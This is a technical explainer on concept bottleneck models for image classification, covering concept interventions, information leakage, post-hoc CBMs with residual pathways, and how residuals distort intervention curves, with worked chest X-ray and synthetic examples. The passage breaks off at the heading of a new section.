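# Post-hoc concept bottleneck models with residual pathways: judging whether an intervention gain comes from the concepts

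## Concept bottlenecks, interventions and missing concepts

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier with two stages. The first stage, the concept predictor, takes an input such as an image and estimates a list of named attributes that people can label, called concepts. The second stage, the head, computes the final prediction from these estimates alone. A person who spots a wrong estimate can overwrite it and have the head compute again. Ordinary neural networks do not allow this because the numbers in their inner layers have no names.

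*Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who steers a chest X-ray classifier by marking what she finds on the film, such as edema or a fracture. The paper uses two public collections, CheXpert from Stanford Hospital and MIMIC-CXR from a Boston hospital, in which each film has fourteen yes/no labels. The target is the label for whether the film shows any finding at all. The other thirteen labels are the concepts, including edema (fluid in the lungs), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). A program extracted all fourteen labels from radiologists' written reports, so the "true" value of a concept is what the program extracted from the report.

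Suppose a film comes from a patient with edema and no other abnormality. In this example, with invented numbers, the concept predictor gives edema a probability of 0.2 and the other twelve concepts values near zero. From these values, the head computes a probability of 0.4 that the film shows a finding. The final answer is wrong because the model missed the edema.

### Training the two stages

Attribute-based classifiers for faces and animals already existed in 2009, but end-to-end networks soon became more accurate. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. They turned a modern network into a concept bottleneck model (CBM) by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a loss that trains each unit to predict its concept. For an image x with true concepts c and target y, the concept predictor g produces ĉ = g(x) and the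 head f produces the prediction ŷ = f(ĉ).

They compared three ways of training the pair. In independent training, g learns to predict the true concepts from images, while f separately learns to predict the target from the true concepts. This means f receives predicted concepts only once the model is in use. In sequential training, g is trained first and then held fixed while f learns from its outputs, including its mistakes. Joint training fits both at once by minimising the target loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ sets the weight given to concept accuracy. At λ = 0, the concept labels have no effect on training and the model is an ordinary network.

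The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy much. On knee X-rays, where all three versions used ten concepts such as bone spurs to grade arthritis, they had slightly lower error than the ordinary network (a root mean squared error of 0.418 to 0.435, against 0.441). On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts describing wing colour, beak shape and other features, the ordinary network misclassified 17.5% of birds, the joint model 19.9% and the other two about 24%.

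CBMs also differ in the form in which they pass a concept to the head. Suppose the concept predictor gives edema a probability of 0.8. A soft CBM passes on the 0.8, while a hard CBM passes on only zeros and ones. A hard CBM can get these by cutting at 0.5 or, as in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022), by sampling them from the predicted probabilities and averaging the head's answers. Some models instead pass on the logit, the unbounded number that a sigmoid function converts into a probability (about 1.4 for a probability of 0.8). Havasi and colleagues note that the most accurate CBMs use soft values. Part of the reason is leakage, discussed below.

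### Correcting a concept, and the curve that comes of it

A concept intervention replaces predicted concept values with values that a person supplies, usually the true ones, and recomputes the prediction. In the example, the radiologist notices the fluid and changes edema from 0.2 to 1, leaving the other twelve values unchanged. The head then recomputes the probability of a finding, which rises from 0.4 to, say, 0.9.

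An intervention changes a number inside the model and nothing about the patient. The concept doesn't have to cause the target. In an example from Koh and colleagues, a swollen knee does not cause arthritis, but if swelling is correlated closely enough with arthritis, giving the model the correct value for swelling still improves the prediction.

Intervening is harder when the head takes logits, because a concept known to be present has probability 1, and the logit of 1 is infinite. Koh and colleagues instead set a present concept to the 95th percentile of its logits over the training data, and an absent one to the 5th. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, attribute this difficulty to training, which never establishes what value a unit should take when a concept is present. Koh and colleagues also tried a joint bird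 model whose head took probabilities. Its error before any intervention was higher (22.4%, against 19.9% with logits), but interventions worked better.

An intervention curve repeats the procedure over a whole test set, using the dataset's labels in place of the person's input. For each number k, the experimenter picks k concepts for each film, inserts their true values, leaves the rest as predicted, recomputes every prediction and measures performance. For chest films, Laguna and colleagues plot, among other measures, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen film with a finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen film without one. The curve runs from the model's ordinary performance on the left to its performance with the true values of all thirteen concepts on the right.

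The simplest rule is to pick the k concepts at random. Another is to start with the concepts whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5, on the assumption that these are the most likely to be wrong. In *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023), halving the error on the bird task took 43 corrections in random order, but only 12 when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first. Two curves are therefore comparable only if the same rule produced both, except at the right end, where every concept has its true value and the order no longer matters.

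These curves are also somewhat optimistic about how well people can intervene. Koh and colleagues point out that their bird experiment assumes that the expert never misidentifies a concept and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

### Intervenability

Laguna and colleagues condensed the curve into a single quantity, intervenability, which is the expected fall in prediction loss when supplied values replace the predicted concepts:

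intervenability = E[ L(f(ĉ), y) − L(f(c′), y) ]

Here L is the loss on the target and c′ is the concept list after editing. The average is over the films and over the edits that the selection rule could produce. With cross-entropy, the correction lowers the edema film's loss from −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92 to −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, so the film contributes a reduction of about 0.81 to the average. A value of zero means that corrections don't change the loss on average, and a negative value means that they increase it.

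Researchers take a larger value as a sign that interventions are more effective, and often also that the model uses its concepts correctly when it predicts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) treats the response to interventions as a working test of such correct use. It is reasonable to hope that this test works for a strict CBM, because its head predicts from the concepts alone.

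An intervention gain is the difference between performance before and after correction, so a change in either can alter it. In the knee experiment of Koh and colleagues, the independently trained model did slightly worse than the other two before any correction and better than both after all ten concepts were corrected. Some of its larger improvement therefore came from its worse start. An innocent explanation is that its head had learned from true concepts, so predicted concepts, unlike true ones, were unfamiliar input.

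A small intervention gain is not always a fault, and Laguna and colleagues list some harmless causes. If the concepts have no bearing on the target, a good model should ignore them. If the model's internal representation already tracks the concepts almost perfectly, a radiologist who confirms twelve correct concept predictions gives it very little new information.

### When the list of concepts falls short

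Suppose we remove pneumothorax from the thirteen chest concepts. For a film whose only abnormality is a pneumothorax, the correct value of each of the twelve remaining concepts is "absent", as it is for a healthy patient's film. Although the images differ, no head can distinguish the two films from these values alone, however well it is trained and however many concepts the radiologist corrects.

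The standard way to express this uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average, and is zero when the two are unrelated. The conditional form I(Y;X|C) measures how much the image X further reduces uncertainty about the target Y once all the concepts C are known. A concept set is complete when I(Y;X|C) is close to zero. Havasi and colleagues call the assumption that the concepts contain all the information in the image about the target the Markovian assumption of CBMs.

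In an invented example, half of all films show at least one of the twelve remaining concepts, and all of those films count as having a finding. (Support devices such as tubes are excluded because they are a slight exception.) Of the other half, 10% have a pneumothorax and the rest have nothing. In the first half, the concepts determine the label. In the second half, the best possible head can only predict a 10% probability of a finding for every film, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty per film, and the image would remove all of it. Averaged over both halves, I(Y;X|C) is about 0.23 bits.

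Havasi and colleagues also define a completeness score, which is the information the concepts carry about the target divided by the information the concepts and image together carry about it. In the invented case the score is about 0.76, and a complete set of concepts would score 1. For real images, researchers have to estimate both quantities from trained models, so the accuracy of the score depends on how good those models are.

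Real concept sets are usually incomplete, mainly, according to Espinosa Zarlenga, because labelling many concepts for every training image is expensive and nobody can list in advance every attribute that a future task will need. Language models can generate concepts and vision-language models can label them automatically, but he observes that classifiers built this way still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks, which suggests that their concept lists are also incomplete. The problem is worse in specialised fields, where the automatic labellers may not have learned the concepts.

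Missing concepts can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) removed roughly a third of the concepts from each of three synthetic datasets in which the true concepts determined the target. They then trained heads on the true values of the remaining concepts. Accuracy fell from 100% to 79%, 75% and 66%.

### Leakage

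When the concepts omit information that is useful for prediction, training for accuracy encourages the model to pass that information through anyway. Leakage is information in a model's concept representation, or in a separate residual, beyond what the true concept labels contain.

Soft concept scores can encode information beyond the concepts they represent. Havasi and colleagues give the example of cats and dogs, which both have fur and a tail. A jointly trained concept predictor can score fur slightly above tail for every cat, and tail slightly above fur for every dog. Both concepts are still correctly marked "present", but a head that compares the two scores can tell cats from dogs. A chest model without a pneumothorax concept could do the same, for instance by slightly raising the edema score on every film with a pneumothorax. Ordinary CBM training allows this because, as Almudévar and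 colleagues point out, it requires each unit to encode its concept but not to encode only that concept. Hard CBMs with independently trained parts prevent it, since concept values of zero or one can't carry these small differences in score.

Parisini and colleagues measure two forms of leakage. Concepts-task leakage is the information a predicted concept carries about the target beyond what its true value carries. Interconcept leakage is the information two predicted concepts carry about each other beyond what their true values carry. When they removed concepts from the synthetic datasets, leakage rose in eight of the nine settings they tried, as expected if the models were compensating for the missing concepts.

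The information can instead go in a separate residual, which the head receives as a second input. The prediction becomes f(ĉ, ψ(x)), where ψ(x) is an unlabelled summary of the image. Any such route past the named concepts is a residual pathway, or side channel. Koh and colleagues suggested one for incomplete concept sets, but warned that it may carry its own version of a concept such as edema. Correcting edema in the concept list would then leave the side channel's version unchanged.

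Scores that measure only the concept units can miss this route entirely. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a benchmark study, computed both of Parisini's scores for four architectures, with one training run each. A plain CBM scored 0.052 for concepts-task leakage. An energy-based model, which rates how well concepts and labels fit together, had the lowest score of the four, 0.002, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts.

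The two kinds also respond differently to interventions. Correcting edema from 0.83 to 1 removes any extra information encoded in the 0.83, which can make a soft CBM's predictions worse. Correcting concepts does not change ψ(x).

Researchers disagree about how harmful leakage is. Havasi and colleagues argue that leakage inside the concept scores means a supervisor can never be sure why the model raised a concept, so they add a side channel to keep leakage out of the scores. Espinosa Zarlenga counts side channels as leakage too, and argues that a model with an incomplete concept set needs some leakage to be accurate. His point about accuracy is reasonable, but an accurate prediction from such a model no longer shows how much the concepts contributed.

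### Adding concepts to a finished network

So far we have assumed a model trained with concepts from the start. It takes less work to use a finished network and train a probe, a small model that predicts concepts from the network's activations. Koh and colleagues tried this in 2020, and the probes predicted concepts less accurately than bottleneck models did. On knee X-rays, linear probes on the ordinary network had an average concept error of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for the bottleneck models. On birds, the probes got 9% of concepts wrong, compared with 3% for the bottleneck models.

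That gap does not appear in every network and task. On MIMIC-CXR, Laguna and colleagues found that a linear probe on an ordinary network matched a CBM in concept AUROC (0.743 against 0.744), but its average precision, which is more sensitive to how well a model identifies rare positives, was lower (0.170 against 0.224).

Koh and colleagues' warning about their result has held up better. A probe that predicts edema from the activations does not show how to alter them so that only the network's estimate of edema changes. Without a way to do this, nobody can test whether that estimate affects the network's answer. Laguna and colleagues later proposed making the edit by searching for activations close to the original ones from which the probe predicts the corrected concepts. They add that such edits are meaningful only if the activations track the concepts and the probe is accurate.

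A post-hoc CBM avoids the problem by design. It freezes the finished network, puts probes on top and trains a new head on the probes' outputs, so correcting a concept again means changing one input to the head. But the concept list is as incomplete as before and accuracy often suffers, so some designs, such as the hybrid post-hoc CBM (PCBM-h), add back a second predictor that takes the network's full representation.

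One model can outperform another after interventions without making better use of the concepts. For example, a radiologist might supply the true concepts to two chest X-ray models and find that the one with a residual predictor has the higher intervention curve. Its head may make better use of concepts such as edema. Or the residual predictor may have put it ahead before any corrections, which then improved it no more than they improved the other model. Parisini and colleagues caution that good performance under intervention does not rule out leakage, even in models without a residual.

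## Finding the routes by which information passes around the concepts

A model's equations usually show whether it has a residual pathway. If a radiologist supplies the same thirteen concept values for two different films and the predictions can still differ, the residual pathway is the part of the head's input that still comes from the films. For any design, it helps to list the head's inputs and mark which ones a correction changes.

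### Post-hoc CBMs

The post-hoc CBM began as a way to avoid labelling concepts for every training image. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) uses the frozen part of a trained network that turns an image x into a list of numbers called the embedding z.

"Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" begins with a concept bank, which holds one direction in the embedding space for each concept. To find the direction for stripes, for instance, it takes the embeddings of 50 images with stripes and 50 without, and fits a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary. The direction perpendicular to that boundary represents stripes. The example images can come from a different dataset than the network's training data.

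Some networks need no example images. CLIP places images and text in the same space, so the embedding of the word "stripes" can serve as the direction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues got the list of words for each task from ConceptNet, a public graph of everyday facts such as that a cat has whiskers.

The model then projects the embedding onto each direction in the bank, which gives concept i the score

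ĉᵢ = (z · aᵢ) / ‖aᵢ‖²

Finally, a linear head learns to predict the target from these scores. A penalty during training pushes most of its weights towards zero, so a person can read the few that remain. In one model for skin lesions, the concepts with large weights for malignancy included blue-whitish veils and irregular streaks, which dermatologists also look for.

Each score is a signed length with no upper limit, so anyone correcting one needs a rule for turning "present" into a number, such as the percentiles that Koh and colleagues used for logits. Correcting one score leaves the others unchanged, even those of closely related concepts.

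Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, describe the post-hoc CBM as a CBM whose concept loss has weight zero and whose concept directions come from a fixed bank. Fixing the bank also prevents a problem that can occur in joint training, where the target loss changes the concept directions so that, for example, the edema score signals a pneumothorax.

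The scores can still contain more information than the concepts, because each is a real number computed from the whole embedding. Shang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Incremental Residual Concept Bottleneck Models* that the projection is linear and becomes invertible once the bank has as many independent directions as the embedding has dimensions. In two dimensions, for example, the scores for the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) determine both coordinates of z. A head with a bank this large can recover everything in the embedding, so it has no bottleneck even though all its inputs have concept names.

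As in any soft CBM, replacing a predicted concept score with a supplied one removes any extra information the prediction carried, so once every score has been replaced, nothing from the image reaches the head.

### Adding a second predictor

To build a PCBM-h, Yuksekgonul and colleagues first train the concept head as before and freeze it. Then they train a second linear predictor, r(z), which takes the full embedding, and add its output to that of the concept head:

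logit = w · ĉ + b + r(z)

For a task with many classes, each class has its own logit of this form. The residual r learns only what lowers the loss of the sum. It is easy to switch off, because removing r(z) restores the original post-hoc CBM.

They tested both versions on six datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of 10 and 100 kinds of object, COCO-Stuff contains everyday scenes, CUB contains birds, and HAM10000 and ISIC contain skin lesions. The concept bank had 170 general visual concepts for the first three datasets, 112 concepts for CUB and only 8 for the lesion datasets.

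| Dataset and measure | Original network | Post-hoc CBM | PCBM-h |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff, mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB, accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000, AUROC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC, AUROC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The residual added most on CIFAR-100, where the model had to distinguish 100 classes using 170 general concepts. With a bank of 527 CLIP concepts instead, the post-hoc CBM scored 0.600 and PCBM-h scored 0.691, so the residual's contribution fell from 16 points to 9. The ISIC gain is less certain because the standard error of the PCBM-h result was 0.056.

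The PCBM-h accuracies in the last column, measured before corrections, are evidence about the embedding but provide almost no evidence about the concepts. The concept scores and the residual r are both linear in z, so their sum is another linear classifier on z. For CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC, the "original network" in the table was also a linear classifier on z. PCBM-h can therefore match it with any concept bank, even one made of random directions, because r can make up the remaining difference.

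Yuksekgonul and colleagues checked whether the residual overrides the concept head. On both CIFAR datasets, PCBM-h mostly agreed with the post-hoc CBM's confident predictions and changed mainly the low-confidence ones. They report that these changes fixed mistakes, but warn that the residual may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. The CIFAR results are reassuring about predictions that nobody corrects, but a radiologist is most likely to intervene on uncertain or wrong predictions, where the residual has the most influence.

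### The size of a correction

The effect of a concept intervention on PCBM-h follows directly from its equation. Before the correction, the logit is w · ĉ + b + r(z). Afterwards it is w · c′ + b + r(z), because the embedding has not changed and the residual depends on nothing else. Subtracting one from the other gives

change in logit = w · (c′ − ĉ)

The residual cancels out of the correction. Training froze the concept head before fitting the residual, so w and ĉ are the same as in the post-hoc CBM, and the correction is therefore the same too.

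Take a film that does show a finding, with invented numbers. The concept head gives it a logit of −0.5, so the model predicts "no finding". The radiologist corrects edema, which adds 1.2 and flips the decision. The outcome with a residual depends on where the logit started. (The last column gives the fall in cross-entropy, which is this film's contribution to intervenability.)

| Residual | Logit before | Logit after | Probability of a finding | Fall in loss |
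|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.5 | +0.7 | 0.38 to 0.67 | 0.57 |
| −2.0 | −2.5 | −1.3 | 0.08 to 0.21 | 1.04 |
| +0.4 | −0.1 | +1.1 | 0.48 to 0.75 | 0.46 |

The flip occurs with a residual of +0.4 but not with one of −2.0. The correction adds exactly 1.2 in each row, because an additive residual changes the starting point but not the size of the correction.

In the loss column, the film that the model still gets wrong after the correction contributes the most to intervenability, because cross-entropy is steepest where a prediction is confidently wrong. Two models can therefore respond identically to a correction on the logit scale and still get different intervenability scores. Laguna and colleagues expected no real change in the steepness of the intervention curves when they added a linear residual to their post-hoc CBM, and they found none.

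The equation also shows that correcting a concept does not correct the residual, which takes the whole embedding, including the part that lies along the edema direction. Suppose this direction has length one and is perpendicular to the other concept directions. The concept head gives it a weight of 1.2, and the residual adds 0.6. If the network had detected one more unit of edema in the image, the logit would have risen by 1.8. When the radiologist supplies the missing unit by hand, the logit rises by only 1.2, because the residual still uses the original, mistaken amount of edema. This is a simple case of the side-channel problem that Koh and colleagues warned about.

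A residual is complementary if it carries only information the concepts lack, and redundant if it also encodes the concepts. Training PCBM-h does not ensure that its residual is complementary, and can even encourage some redundancy. The penalty on the concept head shrinks its weights, including useful ones, and the residual can then lower the loss by restoring some of the lost weight along the same directions.

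### Deleting a concept from the whole model

Yuksekgonul and colleagues were more interested in global edits than in corrections to single images. A global edit changes the weights of the head, so it affects every later prediction. They tested global edits on photographs from MetaShift, a collection built to study changes in an object's context. In one scenario, every training image of a table also contained a dog, while the test images showed tables with cats. A model trained on these images may treat the dog as evidence for a table.

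The edit set the weight of "dog" for the class "table" to zero and scaled up the remaining positive weights to compensate. Over ten such scenarios, the post-hoc CBM's average accuracy rose from 65.6% to 75.0%. With the residual attached, it rose from 65.7% to 71.3%. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also retrained both models on images from the new setting. The edit achieved about 46% of the gain from retraining in the model without the residual, and roughly 30% in the model with it.

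They suggest that the residual still held information about the dog. This fits the algebra, since deleting the weight removes the same amount from the logit in both models. If the residual has learned its own link between dogs and tables from the same training images, the edit leaves that link intact. The evidence is weak, though, because there were 50 test images per class and the averages had standard errors of two to four percentage points.

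Their user study gave a different result. Thirty volunteers who worked in machine learning saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for a class and chose which to delete, without seeing the accuracy. They did this for nine scenarios, deleting between three and four concepts on average in about half a minute. Accuracy on the affected class rose from 62.0% to 71.9% without the residual and from 64.2% to 73.6% with it. Deleting the same number of concepts at random lowered accuracy by about two points in both models, so the gain depended on which concepts the volunteers chose.

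Here the residual hardly weakened the global edit. These models used CLIP concepts, and a richer concept bank may have left less for the residual to fit. But the scenarios also differed, so the two experiments don't isolate the reason. Together they show that a residual can weaken a global edit, though not always by much.

### Extra units inside the bottleneck

In a hybrid CBM, the residual is a side channel ψ(x), a set of extra unlabelled units beside the concepts in the bottleneck. The head takes both the concepts and these units as input, and correcting a concept does not change the units. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to a 2021 paper by Mahinpei and colleagues.

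If the head is linear, the shift in the logit is again w · (c′ − ĉ), but the extra units can still affect the size of the correction because the weights w may differ from those in a model without them. PCBM-h fixes the concept weights before the residual is added, whereas a hybrid CBM can train the concept units, the extra units and the head together. If an extra unit learns to detect edema, the head can give most of the weight to that unit and little to the edema concept. Suppose edema would have had a weight of 1.2 in a strict CBM but has only 0.3 in the hybrid. The radiologist's one-unit correction then adds 0.3 to the logit instead of 1.2. An additive formula therefore guarantees an unchanged correction only if adding the residual leaves the concept weights unchanged.

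With a nonlinear head, the extra units can also directly change how much each correction affects the prediction. For example, a head might predict a finding when either the edema concept or an extra unit is on. Correcting edema from 0 to 1 then changes the prediction only if the extra unit is off. The response to a concept can therefore look strong or weak depending on which films the experimenter tests.

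Marcou and colleagues propose a model in which a correction updates the residual units as well.

### Turning the residual into named concepts

A residual would do less harm if people could name what it contains. Shang and colleagues try to do this with the Incremental Residual CBM, which they build on CLIP embeddings. The model starts with a base bank of named concepts and a few extra vectors with random values. It projects the embedding onto all of them, then predicts by adding the outputs of two linear classifiers, one on the scores for the named concepts and one on the scores for the extra vectors.

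Training alternates between the two parts. For each batch of images, one update fits the named classifier without the extra vectors. A second update holds the named classifier fixed and adjusts the extra vectors and their classifier to reduce the remaining errors. This gives the named concepts priority in explaining the target. At this stage the model resembles PCBM-h, and correcting a named concept again shifts the logit by w · (c′ − ĉ).

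The method then replaces the unnamed vectors one at a time. It removes one and adds a new vector to the named side, starting from the average of the existing concept embeddings plus some noise. During training, the target loss moves this vector to where it best improves predictions, and a similarity loss pulls it towards the most similar entries in a large list of candidate names, made up of nouns and adjectives from a dataset of labelled scenes. Once the vector stops changing, the method adds it to the bank under a name from the list, and the process repeats until no unnamed vectors remain.

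In one example, the base concepts could not reliably separate honeybees from dragonflies, or peaches from hawthorn fruit. The procedure added "nectar", which helped with the insects, and "rough", which helped with the fruit.

On CIFAR-10, a bank of 237 base concepts and 10 discovered ones reached 88.0% accuracy. PCBM-h reached 87.6% with 175 concepts and its residual, and a linear classifier on the CLIP embedding reached 88.6%. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding accuracies were 67.9%, 66.8% and 70.0%. Naming the extra directions therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on these tasks.

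The method did less well on birds. Discovery raised accuracy on CUB from 59.9% to 62.4%, still below the 65.1% of a CBM trained on labelled concepts. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that it remains difficult to build a good list of candidates for such fine distinctions. The procedure can only find concepts that are on the list, so it will miss the difference between two similar sparrows if the list has no word for it.

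The names may also fit the vectors poorly. The similarity loss compares each new vector with its five closest candidates, not with a single word, and its weight was only 0.1. The vector called "nectar" therefore lies somewhere near the word, at a point that also helps to classify the training images. When Shang and colleagues reduced the weight further, the discovered vectors resembled the candidates very little.

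After the conversion, the model has no separate residual, so a person who supplies all the scores, including the one for nectar, overwrites everything the head receives from the image. How useful this is depends on whether the names describe what the scores measure. If the "nectar" vector actually responds to flowers in the background, an accurate answer about nectar may be the wrong value to supply.

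### Editing a network that has no bottleneck

A black-box network has no concept units to overwrite, so Laguna and colleagues use a probe to edit its activations. They split the network at an inner layer. The lower part turns the image into an activation vector z, and the upper part, the head, turns z into a prediction. A small validation set with concept labels is enough to train the probe q.

When a person supplies concept values c′, the method runs the head on the edited vector z′ that minimises

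λ · L(q(z′), c′) + d(z, z′)

where L is the concept loss of the probe and d is the distance between the old and new activations. The probe's prediction from z′ need not match the supplied concepts exactly. A larger λ produces a closer match and a larger change to the activations. For concepts that the person does not correct, c′ contains the probe's own predictions, so the edit tries to leave those alone.

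The case of a single concept shows what such an edit can reach. Let the probe for edema be linear, with logit a · z + b, and suppose the edit should bring this logit to a value t. Any change to the activations has a part along the probe direction a and a part perpendicular to it:

z′ − z = k a + n, where a · n = 0

The probe's logit changes by k‖a‖², to which n contributes nothing. But n does add to the length of the change, whose square is k²‖a‖² + ‖n‖². The shortest edit that reaches t therefore has n = 0, and it is

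z′ = z + ((t − a · z − b) / ‖a‖²) a

The best edit still lies along a when an inexact match is allowed, because dropping n from any proposed edit leaves the probe's loss unchanged and reduces the distance. This assumes Euclidean distance, which Laguna and colleagues used in their main experiments. They search for the minimum with Adam, an optimiser that scales each coordinate separately, so a search that stops before converging may end slightly off the line.

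The head still receives every component of the activations that is perpendicular to the probe direction. For example, suppose a layer has two units with activations z = (−1, 2). The probe uses only the first unit, so its logit for edema is −1, a probability of 0.27. The radiologist says edema is present, and the edit raises the logit to 2, a probability of 0.88. The activations become (2, 2). If the head computes half of the first unit minus the second, its logit rises from −2.5 to −1.0. The prediction stays negative because of the second unit, which the edit did not change. This unit has the same role as the residual in PCBM-h, although nobody designed it as a residual.

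For a linear head with weights v, the general result is

change in logit = (t − a · z − b) · (v · a) / ‖a‖²

The effect of the edit depends on v · a, which measures how closely the probe's direction agrees with the head's. When the two are perpendicular, the edit does not change the head's output, even if the probe predicts edema perfectly. This can happen because the head does not use edema at all, or because it gets the same information from other units that vary with edema across the training films.

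With several concepts and linear probes, the edit can move the activations only along combinations of the probe directions, which usually span a small part of the space. Laguna and colleagues edited a 256-unit layer using 30 concepts on their synthetic data, which leaves at least 226 dimensions unchanged even when a person supplies every concept.

### Retraining the head to respond

Since the response depends on how the head treats the probe directions, an obvious remedy is to retrain the head. Laguna and colleagues call their procedure fine-tuning for intervenability. A naive version would simply maximise intervenability, but a model can increase that by making its unedited predictions worse. They therefore combine it with the ordinary prediction loss. Writing "before" and "after" for the losses before and after an edit, the quantity to minimise becomes

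before − (before − after) = after

The loss before the edit cancels, leaving only the loss on edited activations. A more general version keeps both losses, with weights 1 − β and β. The experiments used β = 1, which is practical because only the head needs training, while the activations and the probe can stay fixed.

Each training step takes a batch from the labelled validation set, sets a random half of the concepts to their true values, and edits the activations to match. It then updates the head to predict the target better from the edited activations. Across many batches, the concept information along the probe directions is more reliable in the edited activations than in the originals, so the head can gain accuracy by giving it more weight. In the linear case, this means a larger v · a for concepts that help predict the target.

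The procedure leaves the other route open. During fine-tuning, the head still receives the perpendicular part of z, and the loss doesn't penalize the head for using it. This is deliberate, because that part may hold information that the concept list lacks. A fine-tuned network can therefore respond strongly to corrections and still depend on much else in the image.

As a simpler comparison, Laguna and colleagues also tried appending the concepts to the activations. The new head takes the full vector z and one slot for each concept. A slot holds the concept's true value if someone has supplied it and 0.5 otherwise. During training, they randomly set about half of the slots to 0.5 so the head learns to handle missing values.

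This variant does not use predicted concepts. Before anyone intervenes, every slot holds 0.5 and the prediction comes entirely from z. An intervention on edema changes one slot from 0.5 to 0 or 1 but does not change z, so the network's encoding of edema stays in place even if it is wrong. If the film shows edema and z indicates that it does not, the head receives conflicting signals. Its output then depends on how useful each signal was during training. If z already predicted the training targets well, using the slots would have done little to improve the head's predictions during training.

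### What a correction reaches in each design

A full correction removes all image information from the head's input in a post-hoc CBM and in a fully converted Incremental Residual CBM, but leaves some in the other designs.

| Design | What enters the head | What an intervention changes | What it leaves fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc CBM | Scores for the named concepts | The corrected scores | The uncorrected scores; nothing after a full correction |
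| PCBM-h | Concept scores, plus a residual r(z) added to the output | The corrected scores, which shift the logit by w · (c′ − ĉ) | The uncorrected scores and all of r(z) |
| Hybrid CBM | Concept units and unlabelled units | The corrected concept units | The uncorrected concept units and all unlabelled units |
| Incremental Residual CBM, before conversion | Scores for named concepts and for unnamed vectors | The corrected named scores | The uncorrected named scores and all unnamed scores |
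| Incremental Residual CBM, after conversion | Scores for original and discovered concepts | The corrected scores, if the names of discovered concepts are accurate enough to use | The uncorrected scores; nothing after a full correction |
| Edited black box, linear probe | The activation vector z | The part of z along the probe directions | Everything in z perpendicular to those directions |
| Black box fine-tuned for intervenability, linear probe | The activation vector z | The same part of z, to which the retrained head can respond more strongly | Everything in z perpendicular to the probe directions |
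| Black box with appended concepts | All of z, plus one slot per concept | The slots, from 0.5 to the supplied values | All of z, including its own encoding of the concepts |

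## Reading an intervention curve against what the concepts alone can give

A residual that supplies information the concepts lack lifts the whole intervention curve, and it can also change how far the curve rises when somebody corrects a concept. A ranking by performance after correction mixes these effects. To separate them, take four readings from each curve:

- the starting level, which is the performance before any correction
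- the rise in points, which is the end point minus the start
- the relative rise, which is the end point divided by the start
- the gap between the end point and the concept-only reference, which is the performance of a good predictor given the true concepts and nothing else

### Four classes from two bits

Suppose every image has two independent yes/no properties, C and U, each present in half of all images. C is a named concept, while U has no name or label. Together they determine the class, so there are four equally likely classes. The concept predictor gets C right for 80% of images. A residual gets U right for 90%, and its mistakes are independent of the concept predictor's.

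A concept-only model has to guess U, so it gets both bits right with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. Once a person corrects C, this probability rises to 1 × 0.5 = 0.50.

With a complementary residual, which carries U but no information about C, the curve starts at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and ends at 1 × 0.9 = 0.90.

A third model has a redundant residual that carries U and also its own estimate of C, again right 80% of the time. Its head uses both bits from the residual and gives the concept unit no weight, so correcting the concept leaves the model at its starting 0.72.

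| Model | Start | End | Rise in points | End divided by start | End minus reference (0.50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept-only | 0.40 | 0.50 | 10 | 1.25 | 0 |
| Complementary residual | 0.72 | 0.90 | 18 | 1.25 | +40 points |
| Redundant residual, concept unit ignored | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0 | 1.00 | +22 points |

The correction raised the chance of having C right from 0.8 to 1 in both models, but accuracy rose by 18 points in the model with the complementary residual and by 10 in the other. If a is the chance of having C right before the correction and b is the chance of having U right, accuracy goes from a × b to b. The gain in points is (1 − a) × b, so it is larger when the model has U right more often. The ratio of accuracy after the correction to accuracy before it is 1/a, which does not depend on b.

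The 18 points are still a real benefit, and a hospital deciding whether a radiologist's time is well spent should count them, whatever their source. But they don't show that the second model makes better use of C.

The size of a relative gain also depends on the denominator. Correcting C removes 17% of the concept-only model's errors (0.60 to 0.50) and 64% of the errors of the model with the residual (0.28 to 0.10). Someone who plots error instead of accuracy could conclude that the residual made interventions several times more effective.

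Cross-entropy leads to the same conclusion as the factor of 1.25. If both models give well-calibrated probabilities, the loss on the class is the loss on C plus the loss on U. The concept-only model's loss falls from 1.72 to 1.00 bits, and the other model's falls from 1.19 to 0.47 bits. Both losses fall by 0.72 bits, so the two models have the same intervenability. The other model could be a PCBM-h, since its residual can add the term for U to each class's logit.

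Ranking the models by their scores after correction puts the redundant model 22 points above the concept-only model (0.72 versus 0.50), even though correction did not improve the redundant model's score. Its flat curve shows this, and so would replacing C with random values, a test that a later section describes.

### The same bits with a different target

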